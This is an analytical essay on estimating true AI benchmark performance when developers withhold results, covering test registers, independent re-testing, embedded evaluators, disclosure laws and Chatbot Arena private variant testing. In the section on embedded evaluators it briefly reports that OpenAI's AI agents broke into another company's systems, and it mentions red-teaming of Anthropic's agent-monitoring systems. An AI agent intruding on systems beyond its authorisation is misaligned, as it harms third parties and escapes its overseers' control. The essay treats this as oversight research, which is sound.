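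Comparing AI models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks is a similar problem, and an analyst could in principle fit a separate publication rule for each developer. But in simulations with only five to ten studies per type of comparison, a single two-parameter rule generally did best, even when that rule was wrong.

### A register of AI tests

A register of AI tests would supply the first equation. In the invented example, it would show that developers ran 200 tests, so 90/p1 + 30/p0 = 200. This equation alone allows means from 58 to 74.

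Planned sample size cannot provide the second equation within one fixed benchmark. Every model answers the same questions, so n and √n are constant across results, and the second equation is the first multiplied by √n.

Differences in benchmark length are unlikely to help much. The number of patients is useful in medicine because it predicts t, which influences publication. AI announcements mostly present percentages. If developers use these to decide what to publish, the number of questions would have to predict the percentage to be useful. A longer benchmark measures a score more precisely, but there is no general reason for the score to be higher or lower.

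Another recorded variable must therefore replace sample size. A model's strength would work in the example, where it gives the equation 63/p1 + 9/p0 = 100. A register could also create a variable by asking for a forecast of each score before the test. Forecasts would predict scores well and take many values. But a developer may be keener to publish a result that beats its own forecast, which would violate exclusion. If outsiders made the forecasts and kept them secret until the developer had decided what to publish, the developer couldn't react to them directly. The forecasts could still resemble the developer's own expectations, since both would depend on public information about the model.

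The STREAM checklist, which Reed and colleagues applied to model reports, covers the exact model version, the number of questions, the number of runs, the methods used to get the best performance out of the model, and whether the developer stated in advance what result would overturn its conclusions. A register would also need to record these details before the test, with a separate entry for each setting. Otherwise a developer could try five prompts under one entry and publish the best result.

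The greatest difficulty is making the list complete. Medical journals can refuse unregistered trials, but an AI company publishes on its own website. Suppose that developers left 20 of the 70 withheld low scores off the register, 6 from strong models and 14 from weak ones. The two equations would then be

63/p1 + 9/p0 = 94

27/p1 + 21/p0 = 86,

and the estimated mean would be 62.2 instead of 60. If developers registered only the 120 tests whose results they published, the estimate would be 70, the same as with no correction. The maintainer of an index could refuse to list scores from unregistered tests, but this would not reveal a test that a developer had neither registered nor published.

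### AI tests whose size varies

Some AI tests resemble clinical trials more closely. In an uplift study, researchers give some participants access to a model and compare their performance on a task, such as planning a dangerous experiment, with that of participants who don't have the model. The researchers choose the number of participants in advance, and the standard error of the result depends on that number. The medical method could apply almost unchanged, although β₁ would probably be negative, since a developer would rather report that its model gives no significant help with dangerous tasks. But these studies are expensive, and there may be too few of them to fit a publication rule.

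Red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, also vary in size. Three successes in 20 attacks and 30 in 200 both give a success rate of 15%, but the standard errors are about 8.0 and 2.5 percentage points. If a company's limit is 10%, the first result is 0.6 standard errors above it and the second is 2.0. A company that withholds only clear breaches would be more likely to withhold the second. The planned number of attacks would then predict the statistic that determines publication, as the number of patients does in medicine. The planned number is necessary because testers who stop as soon as they succeed make the actual number depend on the result.

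The number of attempts per task is useful in the same way only if the score is an average over attempts. Some scores are instead the chance of at least one success in a given number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the score is 5% for one attempt and 54% for 15. The number of attempts then changes what the score measures, so an analyst should treat the two figures as results under different settings.

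### Re-testing a random sample of withheld results

An independent body could measure some of the withheld scores instead of inferring them from a publication rule. It would take the list of withheld results from the register, draw a random sample and run those tests itself. Survey statisticians call this two-phase sampling. In 1946, Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz set out a version for people who do not answer a survey, in which the survey team visits a random sample of them and uses their answers to represent the rest.

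Suppose that developers published N_p results with a mean of Ȳ_p and withheld N_w, and that the independent body re-tests m of the withheld results and finds a mean of ȳ_m. The estimated target mean is

(N_p × Ȳ_p + N_w × ȳ_m) / (N_p + N_w),

and its standard error is

N_w / (N_p + N_w) × S × √(1/m − 1/N_w),

where S is the standard deviation of the withheld scores.

In the example, developers withheld 10 high scores and 70 low ones, which have a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 13.3. If the re-tests found that mean exactly, the estimate would be (120 × 70 + 80 × 45) / 200 = 60. A standard error of 1 point requires

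0.4 × 13.3 × √(1/m − 1/80) = 1,

which gives an m of 21. The shadow variable method had a standard error of about 3.6 points on the same data. The required sample grows very little with the number of results. If developers had run 200,000 tests and withheld 80,000 in the same proportions, 28 re-tests would be enough.

The body would not know the standard deviation in advance, so it could plan for the worst case, in which half of the withheld scores are high, and run 36 re-tests. The larger sample also guards against drawing no high scores. That would happen in about 4% of random samples of 21, and the formulas would then give a mean of 58 with a standard error of zero.

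Sampling strong and weak models separately would make the estimate somewhat more precise. Developers withheld 28 results from strong models and 52 from weak ones, but the strong models' scores vary more. Ten re-tests from each group would give a standard error of 0.94, compared with 1.03 for 20 drawn from the whole list.

Two-phase sampling is a form of inverse probability weighting. Each of the 21 re-tested results had a 21 in 80 chance of selection, so it counts about 3.8 times, while each published result counts once. The independent body knows these probabilities, unlike those of publication, because it chose them, so it does not need to assume anything about why developers withheld a result. The standard error comes only from the random draw, so it is unaffected if one communications team decided on hundreds of results together.

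Without a register, the body could still re-test a random sample of the blank cells in a public table to estimate the mean over all model-test pairs. In the earlier version of the example, with its 100 untried, low-scoring pairs, the 180 blank cells would have a mean of 42.2, and the estimate for all 300 pairs would be the correct 53.3.

### Fitting the publication rule to independent scores

Re-tests can also supply publication probabilities. Suppose the body re-tests 40 of the 80 withheld results and finds 5 high scores and 35 low ones. Doubling these counts to represent all 80 gives 10 and 70, so the publication probabilities are 90/100 = 0.9 for a high score and 30/100 = 0.3 for a low one. If scores take many values, the analyst can instead fit a logistic regression of publication on the score, counting each re-tested result twice.

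This gives the same mean as the direct method for the tests in the register, but the weights can be reused. If developers published 180 high and 30 low scores the next year, the weights would give an estimated 200 high and 100 low results, with a mean of 66.7 instead of the unweighted 74.3. Reusing the weights avoids another round of testing but assumes that developers have not changed their publication rule.

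However, the developer decided whether to publish based on its own score, and the independent body may get a different one. Suppose that a re-test gives the opposite score one time in ten. Even if every test were re-run, the publication probabilities would appear to be 0.84 for a high score and 0.36 for a low one, because each group would include some results for which the developer had obtained the opposite score. Weighting the published scores by the inverse of those probabilities gives a mean of 62.5.

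The direct method is less sensitive to this problem. Combining the developers' published scores with re-tests of the withheld results would give 61.2. Using re-tests for both would give 60, because the errors cancel in this example. The body should therefore re-test some published results too.

Epoch's re-runs of GPQA Diamond came close to the reported scores, but differences in method can affect scores more than random error does, as the two versions of the virology test showed. A re-test under different settings produces a new result and does not recover the withheld one.

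Several organizations, including Epoch, already run their own tests. Their results show what a model scores on a test, but not whether the developer had already run that test and withheld the result. The organizations also choose the models and tests that interest them, so their results are not a random sample of the blank cells.

Still, an organization that tested every model on a benchmark could estimate how often developers both run and publish a test at each score level. In the example with 300 pairs, 90 of 100 high scores and 30 of 200 low scores would be public, giving probabilities of 0.9 and 0.15. Weighting the public scores by the inverse of these probabilities gives the correct mean for all the pairs, 53.3, but the probabilities do not distinguish results that developers withheld from tests they never ran.

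### Models and settings that outsiders cannot reach

An outside body can re-test only the models it can use. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) observe in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside evaluators work through an API, which lets them send questions to a model and receive its answers. Developers sometimes give them a version without safeguards or a model that is not yet public. But according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before its release.

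Outsiders mostly cannot re-test earlier versions or models that a company uses only internally. They may also lack the company's prompts, software tools or private test questions. A company can also refuse to submit a model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing to a leading British AI safety institute.

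If the results that cannot be re-tested differ from the rest, the estimate can be biased even when re-tests are chosen at random. Suppose that 40 of the 80 withheld results come from unreleased models and that all 40 are low. The other 40 contain 10 high scores and 30 low ones, so their mean is 50. An analyst who used 50 as the mean of all 80 would get a target mean of 62, which is 2 points too high. Re-testing more released models would not reduce this error. It could be larger if companies refuse access to models they expect to do badly.

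### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators could reach many of these results. They work inside a company, usually in its offices, with access to internal systems, staff and documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when a staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into another company's systems. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved.

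The companies have since made broader arrangements. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have employee-like access and publish the results of its risk assessments. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Anthropic can still require redactions.

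METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large report under this arrangement, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it did not want confidential details to help its competitors make faster progress.

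METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can learn from the table that some evidence exists without seeing it, which is part of what a register would provide. But the table covers only the evidence that mattered for one question, not every test that Anthropic ran, and METR says that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they hide.

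METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had similar limits. The evaluators had seen five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's risk report, and they tried to mark where their conclusions relied on nonpublic evidence.

Redacting a result for commercial reasons can still be self-censoring. Evidence that AI greatly speeds up research is probably more useful to competitors than evidence that it doesn't, so the size of the effect may influence whether the company redacts the result.

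OpenAI's agreements cover narrower projects. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Delayed results are missing only temporarily, but if unfavourable results take longer to appear, the public average will be too favourable at any given time.

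Transluce's assessment comes closest to examining which tests a company runs. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. Their report could reveal that OpenAI had run one of these tests without publishing the result. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This would help readers judge what a report leaves out, but it is different from a right to list withheld results.

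OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but praises the choice of assessors and the value of their investigations.

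Common rules might make such reports more useful for correcting averages, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least quarterly. Under their proposal, companies could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and evaluators would say whether the redactions affect their conclusions.

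Readers would need much less disclosure to work out a mean. In the example, an evaluator with access to all the results could report that developers had withheld 80 results with a mean of 45. Readers could then calculate the target mean of 60 without weights, and no individual score would become public. If the company allowed the evaluator to disclose only how many tests were run on strong and weak models, readers could still estimate the mean with the two equations above, as long as exclusion held.

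### Legal duties to report evaluations

Laws could require companies to disclose such figures, but current reporting duties focus on risk. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for models that companies use internally. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess the catastrophic risks of this use and submit summaries of their assessments every quarter. These summaries may show officials that an assessment took place, but they need not list every test and are not public.

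New York's RAISE Act also provides for private reports to regulators. The government sees the results in these reports, but they are still missing from public averages. An outside analyst would not learn from the reporting duty alone that the developer had run the test.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to describe in their model reports how they have used a model and expect to use it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators conduct model evaluations. These evaluators know which tests they ran, but not necessarily which other tests the company ran. Neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what companies should disclose or publish about internal models.

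Illinois's SB 315 instead requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. If a law also required a register, the auditor could compare it with the company's internal records and look for tests the company had left out.

Charnock, Moreno and their co-authors propose that developers report internal models' scores on selected benchmarks after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They suggest RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test research and programming skill, but acknowledge that such tests can be difficult to run and may be becoming too easy for the best models. A fixed list and schedule would give developers less room to choose favourable results. If developers complied, the publication probability for these tests would be close to 1 whatever the score, so the results would need almost no weighting.

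An AI regulator that received complete results, as the FDA did for the antidepressant trials, could publish the number and average of the withheld results for each type of test, even if it had to keep the individual scores confidential.

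## Publication rules that weighting cannot undo

Without such figures, an analyst has to use the published results to represent the withheld ones. This works only if developers publish some results at every score that occurs, and if the analyst has the right publication probability for each score. Several plausible publication rules violate one of these conditions.

### Thresholds

A developer might publish a result only if the score reaches a cut-off. The publication probability below the cut-off is then zero, so positivity fails. Suppose developers in the running example never publish a 40 but still publish an 80 with probability 0.9. The true mean is 60, but the public sees 90 scores, all of them 80. The Hájek estimate is therefore 80 whatever the weights. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate is 8,000 / 200 = 40, because the 100 low scores add nothing to the total but still count in the divisor.

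An analyst who knew the probability of 0.9 and the count of 200 would notice the problem. The weights add up to 100, so the other 100 results must have scores that developers never publish. If 40 is the only other possible score, the mean is 60. On a real test many low scores are possible, and the analyst would learn only how many results fall below the cut-off, which leaves a range of possible means. The analyst could get a single answer by assuming that scores follow a bell curve and fitting it to the published upper part, but could not use published scores to check whether the assumption holds below the cut-off. Re-testing a random sample of withheld results still works, because the independent body draws from the whole list.

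Economists have long studied why a company might adopt a cut-off. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. A sensible buyer would wonder about the charts the salesman didn't show. In 1981, Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each showed that such suspicion can force a seller to reveal everything, a result known as unravelling.

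Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, everyone knows each developer ran the test, publishing is free, and any score published is honest. Each developer wants readers to think its score is as high as possible. If only developers with scores above 50 published, readers would assume that the others scored about 25 on average, so a developer with a 45 would do better to publish. Once everyone above 25 publishes, that average falls to about 12.5, so more developers publish, and this continues until only a developer with a zero has nothing to gain by publishing. According to Dye, in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, most theories at the time implied that full disclosure is optimal when companies can make credible announcements.

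Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure harms the discloser, for instance by helping competitors. Suppose the harm is equivalent to losing 10 points of score. If developers publish only above a cut-off of c, readers assume that a silent developer has c/2 on average. A developer at the cut-off is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so c − 10 = c/2, and c is 20. Developers with scores below 20 stay silent even though readers know they are hiding a low score.

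Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's earnings. One answer is that outsiders may not know whether the information exists. If the chance that a developer ran the test is q, its silence could mean a hidden low score or no score at all. The cut-off equals the readers' average guess about a silent developer, which in this example works out as

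c = 100 × √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

Developers withhold every score below 33 if q is 0.75, but only those below 9 if q is 0.99. If readers assumed that every missing score meant the test was never run, they would guess 50 for each developer that published nothing, and the cut-off would rise to 50.

The ambiguity of blank cells in AI tables therefore confuses analysts and also makes it safer for a developer to withhold a bad result. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye models investors who may find out whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the lower the firm's cut-off for disclosure. A register of AI tests would let readers see whether a developer had run a test, so it might persuade developers to publish more results as well as showing how many they withheld.

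Outside information can also change the cut-off. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models a firm whose investors have private information. In the model, the manager still discloses only sufficiently favourable news, and public information can lead to more voluntary disclosure. In a model by Guttman and Kremer (2024), investors may see a news report that could be false. An informed manager always discloses values above a high threshold, never discloses values below a low one, and discloses those in between only some of the time. Weighting could correct for the middle range but not for the values that are never disclosed.

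These models assume that a company cares only about its valuation and that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. AI developers have other motives, so their cut-offs are probably less sharp and may differ. Differences between developers help with weighting. Suppose that 30 of the 100 low scores belong to developers whose cut-off is below 40, and 90 of the 100 high scores belong to developers whose cut-off is no higher than 80. The overall publication probabilities are then 0.3 and 0.9, even though no developer publishes at random, and weighting by their inverses gives an average of 60. This fails if the analyst fits a separate rule for each developer, because some developers never publish a 40 and so have no published scores that can represent their low ones.

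### The best of several runs

A developer may instead try several versions of a model, or several settings, and publish only the highest score. Suppose that it makes N runs, whose scores are independent draws from one distribution, and let F(y) be the probability that a run scores y or less. A run that scores y becomes public only if the other N − 1 runs all score lower, so its publication probability is

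π(y) = F(y)^(N − 1).

The published score is y or less only if all N runs score y or less. The distribution of published scores, G, is therefore

G(y) = F(y)^N,

and an analyst who knows N can recover F by taking the Nth root of G.

Suppose developers in the invented example ran every test twice and published the better score, with high and low scores equally likely. A published score would be low only if both runs were low, which happens a quarter of the time. Out of 120 published scores, 90 would be high and 30 low, exactly as before. An analyst who knew that each test was run twice could take the square root of a quarter to find that half of all runs were low, which gives a mean of 60. But the same 120 scores are consistent with any number of runs per test.

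| Runs per published score | Low scores among all runs | Mean of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 70.0 |
| 2 | 50% | 60.0 |
| 3 | 63% | 54.8 |
| 5 | 76% | 49.7 |
| 10 | 87% | 45.2 |

The analyst cannot identify the mean without knowing N, the number of runs a developer makes. N differs between developers, so a single typical value would not be enough.

Even knowing N may not help much. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and developers publish the best of ten runs, a run that scores 50 has a 1 in 512 chance of publication, so it would count as 512 runs. Half of all runs score below 50, but only about one published score in a thousand does. With 200 published scores, the lowest is typically in the high fifties, and the method assigns 59% of all runs to it because the tenth root of 1/200 is 0.59. The estimated mean would be about 66 on average, compared with a true mean of 50 and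 a published mean of 91.

The weights here have infinite variance. A run appears with probability F^(N − 1) and has weight 1/F^(N − 1), so the average squared weight is the integral of 1/u^(N − 1) for u from 0 to 1, which is infinite for any N of 2 or more when scores are continuous. Every score above the minimum has some chance of publication, but that chance can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the stricter form of positivity fails. Most samples contain none of the rare low scores that would carry the largest weights, and in those samples the estimate looks stable but is too high.

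A developer could avoid all this by reporting the number of runs and their average next to the best score.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of choosing among several runs comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their matchups, excluding ties.

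Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under false names, see the ratings privately, and publish only the result they preferred. From January to March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 comparisons and prompted the anonymous models to identify their developers. They found 27 variants from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Including a separate leaderboard for image tasks, Meta's total was 43. These counts are probably too low, because the responses of another 14 models did not show who made them. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

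They could not see the private ratings, so they simulated the advantage. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in its summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text of the revised version and in an appendix. The result depends almost entirely on how much the variants differ. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would therefore require a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 from 20 would require about 27.

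The researchers also ran a small experiment on the real leaderboard. They submitted the same model, Aya Vision 8B, twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Chance could easily explain the first gap. The second is about twice its standard error, taking the reported margins as 95% intervals. The experiment shows that a choice between variants can change a model's rank, but two pairs are too few to estimate well the typical gain from choosing among 27 variants.

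The leaderboard's operator, now called Arena, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary variance. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. The two sides disagree less about the size of the gain than they seem to. With 3,000 votes, the random error in a rating has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. Singh and colleagues' approximation gives a gain of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants, but it is too high for numbers this small, and the exact value for normal errors is about 14 points.

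The remaining dispute is whether real differences between variants are a problem. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operator's technical response, argues that only lucky ratings are, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is right for a reader who wants to know how good the released model is at pleasing Arena's voters, since new votes will gradually correct a lucky rating but will not reduce one that the model deserves. But the target mean includes every variant that the developer tested, so leaving out the worse ones biases the average even if Arena has measured each of them perfectly. In Singh and colleagues' formula, the gain from choosing among variants that really differ remains however many votes there are.

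The argument also assumes that the developer releases the variant that earned the rating. In April 2025, the operator said that Meta should have made it clearer that its listed Llama 4 model was customised to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operator then added the publicly available version separately.

Arena has since changed part of its policy. An older version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, already allowed developers to test several variants and keep results private. In its 2025 reply, the operator promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, mark any score that uses pre-release votes as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, regardless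 of how many variants were tested. The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, had the same rule. If the final rating pools old and new votes, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones would cut a bias of 14 points to about 9.

Developers can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw an unreleased model. Arena refuses to stop a test and promises to release the score only when the model is already public. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every private result permanently and limiting each developer to a small number of variants at once, such as three.

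The formula F(y)^(N − 1) would not correct Meta's rating even if N were known to be 27. Meta's variants were probably not independent draws from one distribution, since a developer can use the votes and conversations from one variant to improve the next. But Arena has the private ratings and could publish their number and average for each company without naming the variants.

### Comparison with rivals

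On leaderboards and in announcements, a score matters mainly in relation to other companies' scores. Suppose developers publish a result with probability 0.9 if it beats the best rival score on the same test, and with probability 0.3 if it doesn't. If rivals score 60 on every test, developers publish an 80 with probability 0.9 and a 40 with probability 0.3, as in the running example.

A year later, rivals have reached 90 on half of the tests. Developers again obtain 100 scores of 80 and 100 of 40, spread evenly over the tests. A score of 80 now trails on half of them, so its average publication probability falls to 0.6, and developers publish 60 of the 80s and 30 of the 40s. An analyst who reused last year's probabilities would get a Hájek estimate of 56, which would suggest that the models had become worse even though only the competition had changed.

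Weighting by the new average probabilities, 0.6 and 0.3, gives the correct overall mean of 60, because it requires only the overall chance that a result with a given score becomes public, whatever the reasons. But those weights are wrong for any part of the data. They give a mean of 53.3 for the tests on which rivals reached 90 and 64 for the others, although the true mean is 60 in both groups. An analyst comparing coding with mathematics, or one company with another, would find differences that don't exist.

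Adding the best rival score to the covariates would solve the problem if the analyst knew what the developer knew when it decided whether to publish. Public tables are an imperfect guide to that knowledge because rivals also withhold results and companies hear about one another's work in other ways. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, cites OpenAI's account of starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Similar rumours could presumably lead a developer to leave a disappointing score out of an announcement.

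### Results chosen as a set

Developers often decide on many results together because the results have to fit into one announcement or report. Suppose the 200 results belong to 100 models, half of them strong and half weak, with two results each. A developer publishes both of a model's results if they average at least 60, and otherwise publishes neither. If a model's two scores are independent once its strength is known, 29 models have two high scores, 42 have one high and one low, and 29 have two low scores. The public sees all 100 high scores and 42 of the 100 low ones.

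A high score is published with probability 1 and a low one with probability 0.42, so weighting by these known probabilities still gives a mean of 60. Positivity holds for single scores but fails for pairs, because no model with two low scores appears. Reweighting single scores cannot recover those 29 models, and an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index would have no data on them.

The shadow variable method fails completely here. A low score becomes public only if the model's other score is high, which is more likely for a strong model, so exclusion does not hold. The public sees 70 high and 21 low scores from strong models, and 30 high and 21 low scores from weak ones. The two equations are

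70/p1 + 21/p0 = 100

30/p1 + 21/p0 = 100.

They contradict each other unless the high scores have zero weight, in which case the estimated mean is 40. The self-censoring model of Li, Miao and colleagues does not allow this kind of dependence either.

A limit on space has a similar effect. If a developer runs ten comparable tests and has room for the best three, a result in the middle of the distribution has about a 9% chance of inclusion on average. But once the other nine scores are known, the result is certain to appear if at least seven of them are worse and has no chance if three or more are better. An analyst would have to model the probability of publishing the whole set given every score in it. This is possible in principle with a register and re-tests, but the number of possible sets of scores grows very quickly, and ten tests with two possible scores each already give 1,024.

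### Safety results

All of these rules assume that a developer prefers to publish high scores. For some safety tests, such as those that measure the rate of successful attacks, the developer would prefer to publish low ones. An analyst can reverse the scale of these tests so that a higher number always means a safer model.

Reversing the scale does not work for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software. A developer might withhold a high score because it would alarm regulators or attract attackers. It might instead publish the score as a warning, or because the skill impresses customers. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It published summaries of benchmark results but withheld details of unfixed flaws. According to Ding, OpenAI's chief executive later called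 the presentation "fear-based marketing".

Competition gives developers another reason not to disclose information. In their paper on models that companies use internally, Charnock and colleagues point out that revealing a large shift of computing power to internal use could push competitors to speed up their own research, and that disclosing how independently a model works could bring public or regulatory scrutiny. They think summaries and confidential reports can address most of these concerns.

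Ding models the competitive motive mathematically. A laboratory has found verifiable evidence that its model is dangerous. A public warning helps defenders, but it also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, so a rival may speed up. The laboratory publishes with probability

(b − Kx) / C,

where b is the benefit of warning people, K is the laboratory's loss if the rival speeds up, x is the chance that it does, and C is the highest possible cost of preparing the report. Laboratories with a technical lead have more to lose, so their K is larger.

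For example, let b be 10, C be 20 and x be 0.5, and let K be 8 for advanced laboratories and 2 for the others. Advanced laboratories then publish 30% of their warnings and the others publish 45%. If half of the laboratories with such evidence are advanced, only 40% of the published warnings come from them, so the public record makes the dangerous findings look less advanced than they are. To correct for this, an analyst would need to know how far ahead each laboratory was, which the laboratories are trying to hide.

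A reward for reporting can change the publication probabilities without changing the mix of published warnings. In the same example, suppose the rival is indifferent between speeding up and keeping to its plans when exactly 40% of warnings come from advanced laboratories. If the reward raises b to 11, the publication rates rise to 33% and 49.5%, and the chance that the rival speeds up rises to 55%. The share of warnings from advanced laboratories stays at 40%, so someone who watched only that share would not notice the change. Ding shows that the share would rise somewhat if rivals differed in how costly they found it to speed up. This is a theoretical model, and Ding says public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

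Developers have different motives for publishing different kinds of safety results, so an analyst who fits one publication rule to all of them can miss large biases. Suppose there are 100 results on resistance to attack, scored as the percentage of attacks that succeed, and 100 on a dangerous skill. In each group, half of the scores are 40 and half are 80. Developers favor attack results that make their models look safe, so they publish a 40 with probability 0.9 and an 80 with probability 0.3. On the dangerous skill, they publish high scores as warnings, so an 80 has a probability of 0.9 and a 40 has 0.3.

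| Test | Scores of 80 published | Scores of 40 published | Published mean | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 15 | 45 | 50 | 60 |
| Dangerous skill | 45 | 15 | 70 | 60 |
| Both together | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The published attack results are 10 points too low and the skill results 10 points too high, so the models appear both harder to attack and more dangerous than they are. Pooling the data hides these errors because both scores then have a publication probability of 0.6, and there seems to be no self-censoring to correct. The pooled mean of 60 is correct but useless, since it averages two unrelated quantities.

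Estimating a separate rule for each kind of test would remove both errors, but would leave fewer results for each estimate. The rules might still have the wrong shape. On a test of biological weapons knowledge, a developer could publish a low score as reassurance and a very high one as a warning, but withhold a middling score that is hard to interpret. The logistic formula that Huang and colleagues used for drug trials cannot represent this pattern, because it can only rise or only fall as the result increases. If low and very high scores were equally common and equally likely to be published, the fitted curve would be flat, and the analyst would conclude that the score had no effect on publication.

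## Predicting unpublished scores from other scores

An analyst who doesn't know the publication rule can predict each missing score from a model of the scores, then average the published and predicted scores. This estimate is usually much more stable than one that gives the published results extra weight, because no published result has to stand for hundreds of others. But it assumes that the missing scores follow the same pattern as the published ones.

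### Completing a table of scores

Suppose that each row of a table is a model, each column is a benchmark, and two scores are missing.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Model B | 60 | 45 | ? |
| Model C | 40 | ? | 20 |

In the filled cells, model B scores three-quarters of what model A does, and model C scores half. If the pattern continues, both missing scores are 30. The completed table has rank one, meaning each score is the product of one number for the model (1, 0.75 or 0.5) and one for the benchmark (80, 60 or 40). In a rank-two table, each model and each benchmark has two numbers, and each score is the sum of two products. The second pair of numbers could allow for models that are unusually good at coding, for example. Low-rank matrix completion finds the numbers that best reproduce the known scores and uses them to fill in the missing ones.

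Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, applied this idea to public AI scores. They gathered scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks from release posts, system cards, technical reports and leaderboards. These scores filled only 7.6% of the model-by-benchmark table. They then merged near-duplicates and kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8, which left 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and a table that was 23.3% full.

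The researchers hid some of the scores and predicted them using different ranks. Rank two, which describes each model with two numbers, gave the smallest errors. Two factors also explained more than 90% of the variation in parts of the table with no missing scores, although these parts were small, such as 11 models on 7 benchmarks. The first factor tracks general capability, and the second separates different kinds of task.

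Their predictor, BenchPress, first converts each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100, and puts all the benchmarks on a common scale. It then predicts a missing value as

model's average + benchmark's average − overall average + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂,

where u₁ and u₂ belong to the model and v₁ and v₂ to the benchmark. The fitting procedure holds the benchmark numbers fixed while it solves for the model numbers, then does the reverse, and repeats. A small penalty discourages extreme values.

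The median error was 4.6 points on published scores that the researchers had hidden at random. In a harder test, they predicted the scores of 27 newer models, using only data from before each model's release and some of that model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one such score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the researchers counted each score they supplied as a prediction with no error.

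They also used the language model GPT-5.5 to predict hidden scores from the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points without the names of the models and benchmarks and 3.5 points with them, perhaps because the names let it reproduce published results from its training data. It could not do this for scores that nobody has published.

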